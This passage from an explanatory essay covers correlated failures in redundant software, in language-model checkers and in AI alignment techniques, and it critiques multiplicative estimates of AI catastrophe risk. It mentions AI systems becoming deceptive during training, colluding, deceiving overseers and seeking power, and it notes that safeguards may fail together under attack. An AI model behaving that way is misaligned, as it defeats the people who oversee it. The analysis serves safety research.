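EPRI's method still includes a minimum. Analysts add one event for unidentified causes and connect it to nearly all operator actions taken after an accident begins. Because it is a single event, the software should count it only once even if it appears in several sequences, which avoids the double counting Presley and colleagues described.

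In April 2026 peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked EPRI to better document its basis for identifying the shared failures. The probabilities also still rest largely on judgement. EPRI derived the 0.0005 from its 2010 guidance on minimum values. It started from 0.00001, raised this to 0.00005 because of the large uncertainty, and multiplied by ten for emergencies that develop too fast for extra staff to arrive and correct the crew.

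## Why separately made versions and AI safeguards can fail together

A crew that misunderstands an emergency can carry the misunderstanding from one action to the next and get several wrong. People who have never met can also make the same mistake, which matters a great deal for software. Programs do not wear out, so if one fails, a fault was already in it, and an identical copy given the same input will fail too, as Ariane 5's second computer did.

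Since the 1970s, some engineers have had separate teams write different programs for the same job and then used the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, the majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates expected the gain to be large enough that each program would need less testing.

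### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run correctly on several million cases.

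The programs rarely failed individually. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on about 1%. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where less than one would be expected.

On average, a pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs. When one program failed, another chosen at random had a 1.8% chance of failing on the same input, compared with 0.05% if failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, β was about 0.018, close to the values for pairs of components in US nuclear plants.

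Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too.

Some of these failures came from the same mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. In another case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

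In the experiment, two programs could also fail on the same input because of different mistakes, since an unusual input sometimes exposed unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a software common-cause failure as a shared defect that a shared trigger activates, but in these cases the programs shared only the trigger.

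Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures. On average, groups of three failed on about 37 inputs in a million, about a nineteenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a "casual programming process", too little testing and too small a task. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

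In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had reported no failure rates. The published failure rates from an earlier UCLA experiment were far higher than Knight and Leveson's, though its inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also thought the UCLA programs had less room to differ, because the 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms.

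The best evidence in the reply is a replication in which four universities wrote 20 programs for NASA using a method close to UCLA's. The team that analysed the programs included one of the critics, and it also rejected the assumption that they failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the failure rate about thirtyfold.

The critics were right that the task was small. The programs averaged 554 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Professional programmers might share fewer mistakes, or more if their training is more alike. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this problem, and they warned that the result might not extend to others.

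### How uneven difficulty creates dependence

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers have no contact and nothing links the programs' faults.

Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. If an engineer picks two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². For any particular input, then, their failures are independent. But the engineer does not know which input will come next, so the figure that matters is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

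P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result the product rule gives. A variance can't be negative, so in this model that result is never too high, and it is exact only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that 5% of inputs are hard and defeat 10.5% of programs, while the other 95% are easy and defeat 0.5%. The average failure probability is

0.05 × 0.105 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.01

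and the probability that two programs both fail is

0.05 × 0.105² + 0.95 × 0.005² = 0.000575

The product rule gives 0.0001, and the variance of θ adds the other 0.000475. Their sum is almost the same as the joint failure probability for two pumps that each fail 1% of the time with a correlation of 0.05. Here the correlation follows from the mixture of inputs and doesn't have to be assumed.

The first program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, but it does not cause the second program to fail. Given that failure, the chance that the input is hard rises from 5% to 52.5%, and the second program's chance of failure rises from 1% to 5.75%. Anyone who already knew that the input was hard would learn nothing more about the second program from the first one's failure.

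Extra programs still help in this example, though less than the product rule implies. Three programs all fail with probability 0.000058, so adding the third makes total failure about ten times less likely, compared with a hundred times if failures were independent. Adding programs stops helping only if some inputs make every program fail. The probability of total failure then cannot fall below those inputs' share of all inputs, which plays the same role as the shared term in the beta-factor model.

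With majority voting, if more than half of all programs would get an input wrong, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Eckhardt and Lee therefore asked whether there might be a best number of versions, beyond which adding more would reduce reliability.

### Using different methods

So far both programs come from the same pool. An engineer can instead require the teams to work differently, for example with other programming languages or other ways of testing, so that they find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

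P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If every input is equally hard for both, the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Otherwise, the covariance is smaller and can be negative.

Suppose 5% of inputs are still hard for each method, with the same failure rates as before, but no input is hard for both. Each program still fails 1% of the time, but the probability that both fail on the same input is now 0.000075, which is less than the 0.0001 expected under independence.

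It is doubtful that this ever happens in practice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They still expect two different methods to do better than one method used twice, provided that the programs are equally reliable. If the second method produces much worse programs, the diverse pair may be less reliable than a pair made with the first method.

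These results are also averages over many possible programs. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, some groups of three programs were less reliable than some single programs, so an engineer with three particular programs still has to find out how often those three fail together. This is practically impossible at the reliability required of airliners. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

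Airbus used diverse software in its A320, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch errors in the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, every version may follow them correctly and still fail.

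### Errors that language models share

Cost used to be the obstacle to N-version programming, but language models have largely removed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Developers also use one model to check another's answers, but this catches an error only if the second model does not make the same one.

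In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
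| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column is a low standard because test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. The figures also don't show how often both models are wrong. They still matter for checking, because when two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement at least reveals a problem.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

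Some apparent errors come from flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it studied failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and that in some cases they agreed on an answer because the question was flawed.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures joint failure more directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on roughly 30% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about one pair in 25,000.

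Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation r between their errors,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With nine judges and r = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached about 94%.

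Kohli found that uneven difficulty accounted for only 7% of that gap, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. This is weaker evidence against Eckhardt and Lee than it seems, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, whereas θ is the proportion of models that fail on it. An item that is easy for people can be hard for nearly every model. The nine judges shared a tendency to see contradictions where people did not, which produced about half of the errors on the items they all got wrong.

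An average correlation between pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails. Imagine three models that each fail half the time, in four equally likely situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: models that fail | A, B, C | A | B | C | 25% |
| Second group: models that fail | None | A, B | A, C | B, C | Never |

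In both groups, any two models fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent, so the correlation between every pair is zero. Yet all the models in one group fail at once in a quarter of cases, while those in the other group never do.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted a little over 2%. Chen attributes the excess to a small set of problems that every model fails, much like the lethal shocks in Atwood's model of component failures. But 17 problems are few, and if the answer keys were wrong for a handful of them, much of the excess would disappear.

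Multiple-choice tests also tend to hide shared failures, because some models will usually guess right even on questions that none could answer without the options. When Chen posed a set of graduate-level science questions without options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

Choosing a checker from a different model family, as is usually advised, did little in one study to prevent both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models using simple classifiers trained to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another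 type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

The benefit was small partly because the checkers were often wrong. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim about 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 8% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.26. As with pumps, the same correlation increases joint errors by a larger factor when each checker is rarely wrong, so using checkers from different families should help more as checkers improve. But Kim and colleagues found evidence that better models also share more of their errors.

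All these studies used fixed sets of questions. An attacker will look for inputs that a safeguard handles badly, so safeguards could fail together far more often under attack than they do on average over test questions.

If agents that share a design also communicate, one agent's mistake can spread to the others, so a joint failure may be partly a common-cause failure and partly a cascade.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven conditions

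Developers hope to combine several techniques for making AI systems safe, so that one still works if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic behind this hope. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. To judge which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

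- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards what they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined results.
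- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then listed seven conditions that might defeat a technique and considered each combination, relying on published research where there was any and otherwise on argument. For example, human feedback may fail if AI systems become so capable that people can't tell whether an answer is true. The table lists the techniques they marked as vulnerable.

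| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Amplification, Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models become deceptive early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
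| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions. They also fit most easily into the way companies already train models, so the easiest combination to adopt is the least diverse. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so they are a more promising pair if developers can use them together, which nobody has shown to be possible.

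Dung and Mai call their assessment exploratory. It is conceptual, and they did not measure any correlation. Some of their judgements are close calls, and their table and text differ in places. For instance, they mark amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting shared conditions also gives them equal weight, although one likely condition could matter more than five unlikely ones.

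The conditions play the same part as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model, except that they may be fixed facts that nobody yet knows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that models become deceptive early in training. If they do, each of two techniques fails with probability 0.3, and if they do not, with probability 0.01. Even if the techniques fail independently in either case, the overall probabilities are

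P(one particular technique fails) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0091

The product rule gives a probability of 0.0015 that both techniques fail, a sixth of the true figure. Replacing one technique with another that also fails 3.9% of the time, but is no more likely to fail when models are deceptive, would lower the true probability to 0.0015. Doing this calculation for real techniques would require estimates of how likely each condition is and how much it weakens each technique. Dung and Mai estimate neither.

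## Arguments that multiply the steps to an AI catastrophe

Dung and Mai asked whether safeguards might fail together. Other writers have estimated the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that lead to one and multiplying their probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) made an influential estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

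Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability, if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
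|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
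| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise, such as one in which somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

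He does not claim much precision. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Conditional and unconditional premises

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities does not assume that his premises are independent, because each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. The 40% for premise 5, for example, applies to a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. He also writes that the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 are true. By the chain rule, the product is exact if his figures are right, though they may be wrong.

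Restatements of the argument can omit the conditions on its premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists the same six premises and explains in a footnote that he treats them as unconditional claims. This causes no problem in his paper, where he disputes whether AI systems would seek power on such a scale and does not multiply probabilities. But a reader who gave each claim an unconditional probability and multiplied the six would be assuming independence.

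The assumption would be false for the later premises, because they refer back to the earlier ones. Power-seeking (premise 4) has to happen before it can grow into the permanent loss of human power (premise 5), so the probability that both premises are true is the probability of premise 5. On Carlsmith's figures, and leaving aside other routes, premise 4 has an unconditional probability of about 14% and premise 5 has one of 5.4%. Multiplying these gives 0.7%, but the probability that both are true is 5.4%.

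Another mistake would be to read the six figures in Carlsmith's table as marginal probabilities. If they were, the joint probability could be anything up to 40%, the lowest of the six, and the product, 5.1%, would be too low by a factor of about eight at most. By comparison, common causes made total failure of the three auxiliary feedwater pumps in the NRC's guidelines about 26,000 times as likely as coincidence did.

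The possible error is smaller here because the premises are much more probable than pump failures. A premise with a probability of 65% can become at most about one and a half times as likely, whatever we learn about the others. Reading Carlsmith's figures this way therefore can't produce the errors of several orders of magnitude that are possible in nuclear calculations. His own range of 1% to 40% is wider than this possible error, so doubts about the individual figures matter more than any dependence he could have overlooked.

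### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to such estimates is to the numbers people put into the formula, not to the formula itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this objection in a 2016 Facebook post, calling the error the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy".

His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

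Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people do not condition properly. They may use absolute probabilities without noticing. Even when they know to assume that every earlier stage has happened, they tend to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, rather than a Trump who had already surprised everyone by winning.

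Suppose an argument has four premises that all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether it is hard to make AI systems safe. If it is hard, each premise is 90% likely to be true, and if it is easy, each is 30% likely. The two cases are equally probable, and the premises are independent within each case. Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs that face hard and easy inputs has the same structure.

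Each premise has a marginal probability of 60%, so the product rule gives 0.6⁴, or 13%. The true probability that all four are true is

½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.33

The chain rule gives the same answer, provided that the forecaster updates after each premise:

| Premise | Chance that safety is hard, given the earlier premises | Marginal probability | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
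| 2 | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 60% | 88% |
| **Product** | | **13%** | **33%** |

By the fourth premise, a forecaster should be nearly certain that safety is hard, but may still update too little even if each premise is labelled "conditional". A forecaster who moves only half as far from 60% as the evidence warrants will use 60%, 67.5%, 72% and 74%, which multiply to about 22%.

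Yudkowsky also thinks that people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. To agree with the markets about Trump, a forecaster had to give him chances of roughly 90% and 80% at the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident to many people. The effect grows with the number of stages. If an event with a true probability of 90% has ten equally likely stages, each needs a conditional probability of 99%. A forecaster who gives each stage 95% will get 60% for the event. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

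The remaining problem is that some of the listed stages may be unnecessary, because there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. Yudkowsky did not think this problem was critical in Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a probability of 2% do happen, and Yudkowsky chose this example after the forecast had begun to go wrong. He accepts that a low initial probability might have been reasonable. The comparison after the fourth stage is stronger evidence, though it still concerns only one forecast, because it tests whether Silver's later figures were properly conditional, and the markets' figure was three times as high as his.

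Carlsmith discusses all three problems in his report and accepts the last one. He calls his result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, though he would be far less worried if he learned that one was false. He can't rule out the other two problems, and they wouldn't have to be severe to matter. Raising four of his figures by less than a fifth each, from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%, brings the overall probability to about 10%. That is close to his revised estimate, though he may have reached that estimate another way.

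### Why break the argument up at all

Carlsmith points out that estimating the conclusion directly, instead of multiplying steps, has its own bias, because someone who considers only the phrase "AI catastrophe by 2070" may not notice how many things have to happen first. He adds that some outcomes do require many steps, and that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. Replying to critics in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted that the multiple-stage problem was an open question but did not think that abandoning multi-step estimates would solve it.

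To check whether the number of premises had lowered his estimate, he rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65% to the arrival of APS systems, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the rest of the path to catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before. If the number of premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher result. But this check is weak evidence, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and admits that he had become used to thinking in six steps.

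Yudkowsky's post also criticized an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of probabilities to judge whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his figures had always been conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought they were much less likely. He also wanted more examples of people using the method, and evidence of whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on the post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. That is an anecdote, but it suggests that listing stages is compatible with good forecasting. Yudkowsky objects to particular mistakes, and a ten-stage estimate that avoids them is as valid as a single-stage one.

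Separate figures also show where people disagree, and the best illustration is what happened when other forecasters answered Carlsmith's questions.

### The superforecasters' two answers

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament, put Carlsmith's premises to its "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and revised their answers, for the last time in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

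| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

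The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Carlsmith was more worried about what happens afterwards, especially premise 5, where his figure is eight times theirs. The overall estimates, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, don't show where they disagree. Part of the remaining difference comes from premise 6, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics rather than prediction. If his 95% for that premise replaced their 40%, the product of the superforecasters' figures would rise to 0.5%.

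Their overall estimate is nearly five times the product of their separate medians. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy at work, with a group reaching a lower figure by multiplying than by direct judgement. But it can happen even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Here is an invented example with two premises:

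| | Premise A | Premise B, if A is true | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Forecaster 2 | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **10%** | **4%** |

The product of the medians is 1%, a quarter of the median overall estimate, although all three forecasters multiplied correctly. Forecasters 1 and 2 both think the outcome is unlikely but disagree about which step will prevent it. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median overall estimate.

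The superforecasters may also have given overall figures higher than the products of their own estimates for the steps. The survey asked whether multiplying gave a different result from a direct estimate, and in which direction. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the group medians alone, so the gap is not good evidence that the superforecasters committed the fallacy, though it is a reason not to quote 0.2% as their view.

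In a related set of answers, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans in all areas, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they thought there was a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These figures multiply to 2.4%, but this result is harder to compare because the questions allow 130 more years for the catastrophe and define the technology differently.

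Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards theirs. He found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. Commenting on his account, a participant in a separate tournament on existential risks disputed that most superforecasters there had engaged with the arguments in any depth.

### Two contest entries

Two essays written for AI forecasting prize contests use the same method and reach much lower estimates than most of their readers expected. The essays differ in how they treat dependence between the steps.

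Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They use Carlsmith's method, with ten steps instead of six, though the outcome they estimate is not a catastrophe. For example, they give a 60% chance to discovering the necessary algorithms, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour, and 70% to avoiding disruption by war. The product of all ten is 0.4%. They concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defend theirs against the charges that it ignores other routes and uses unconditional probabilities.

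Their defence on the second charge is partly convincing. They list steps whose probabilities they adjusted, both up and down, to account for earlier steps. If AGI looks close, they expect the world to build chip factories much faster than it does now, which raises the joint probability. They also expect a higher risk of war and of restrictive regulation, because governments and workers would feel threatened. This negative dependence lowers the joint probability, and an analyst who assumed that all dependence raises it would miss the effect.

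It is harder to tell whether they updated far enough. The amount of computing power that an AGI needs affects at least two of their steps, much as the difficulty of safety affects every premise in the example above. They think this amount could be 10,000 times higher or lower than their estimate for the human brain, or differ by even more. If running costs fall below $25 an hour, the requirement is probably low, which should also make it easier to manufacture enough chips, a step they give a 46% probability. They do say that their unconditional probability for rapid construction of factories and power plants would be substantially lower, but they don't say how much lower.

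At least one of their figures looks unconditional. They get a 95% chance of avoiding a severe depression from a rate of one depression in 200 years, halved because a depression might not delay AGI by enough to matter. But this step comes after the ones on war and pandemics, and a world that has avoided both should be less prone to depressions. The error here is tiny, since no correction can raise 95% by more than about a twentieth, but small errors matter more when they are repeated. If each of the ten figures were a tenth below its correct value, the result would be too low by a factor of nearly three, and the corrected estimate would be a little over 1%. To reach 10%, the ten figures would need a geometric mean of about 79%, and theirs is 58%.

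The other essay does assume independence, but between survey answers rather than between events. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 entry that Bates also posted online as Froolow, starts from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They were told to assume that somebody builds AGI, and they answered questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises. Bates then simulated 5,000 estimates, each made by picking an answer to each question at random from the pool and multiplying the answers together. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate is 1.6%.

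The program draws each answer separately, so it can combine one person's view of the first premise with another's view of the second. This removes any correlation between a person's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 20% to each of six premises and another gives 90%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If the program mixes their answers at random, the average product is only 2.8%, because it seldom draws the high answer for all six premises.

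Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation and, in a reply to readers, recalculated the results with each person's answers kept together:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers therefore lowers the estimate by between 30% and 45%. The choice of average makes a much bigger difference. Bates prefers the geometric mean of the odds, which a few very low values can lower a lot. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 20% risk, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 1.6%. Someone betting without knowing which world is real should use 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining several people's opinions, which is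 a different task.

Bates mainly argues that the spread matters more than any average, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The simulation can't establish this, because its 5,000 results are mixtures of 42 people's opinions, and the share below 3% depends on how those people disagree.

### When any of several routes is enough

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to hold, just as a redundant system fails only if every train fails, so overlooking positive dependence between the premises makes catastrophe look too unlikely. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point about a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that if we have no grounds for favouring one probability over another, the way the layers are related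 makes disaster more likely than it first seems.

Some critics think the structure of these arguments is itself misleading. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that it directs attention to avoiding a catastrophe rather than to reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely, which may bias estimates of the risk downwards. He likens this objection to one by Nate Soares, another reviewer, who thinks it more natural to see many ways for things to go wrong, any one of which is enough to cause a catastrophe.

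In that picture humanity survives only if everything goes right. If survival takes five successes, each 80% likely, the product rule gives a 33% chance of survival and 67% of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's objections all apply to this calculation too, but here the errors exaggerate the danger. A world competent enough to succeed at the first four tasks will probably succeed at the fifth, a forecaster may be too timid to give a step 98%, and there may be ways to survive without all five. A pessimist can also be tempted to list more steps.

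Assuming independence can also mislead when estimating the combined risk from several routes to catastrophe. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a probability of 10%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But suppose every route requires AI systems capable of deceiving the people who oversee them. If there is a 20% chance that such systems exist, and each route then independently has a 50% chance of happening, each still has an overall probability of 10%. The chance of at least one is now just under 20%, because there is an 80% chance that none of the routes is possible. Treating them as independent would overstate the risk more than threefold. Including an eleventh route that depends on the same condition would add almost nothing to the total risk.

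Both descriptions are legitimate, and with correct conditional probabilities they must give the same answer. Carlsmith also restated his premises as reasons why things would be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. If a forecaster finds that "six things must go wrong" leads to 5% and "five things must go right" leads to 67%, then some of the conditional probabilities are wrong, and how the steps are framed is no reason to trust either result more.

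### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

Engineers estimate dependence by counting past failures. The data can be sparse, as with the two complete common-cause events at US nuclear plants between 2017 and 2020, but they record real events. Even Humphreys, who scored designs by judgement, had published beta factors to guide him. There are no records for Carlsmith's premises. Nobody can look up how often a civilisation with strong incentives to build dangerous AI went on to lose control of it, so there is no equivalent of the beta factor, and a figure from pumps or diesel generators can't replace it.

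The AI case also has no repeated trials, so its joint probability does not describe a frequency. A plant's pumps face easy and hard conditions on different days, so a joint failure probability of one in 1,000 means that they will fail together about once in 1,000 demands. The difficulty of making AI safe is presumably the same every day. In the example with four premises, the 33% is an average of two very different probabilities, 66% if safety is hard and less than 1% if it is easy. A forecaster would therefore learn more by investigating how hard safety is than by refining the estimates for the separate premises.

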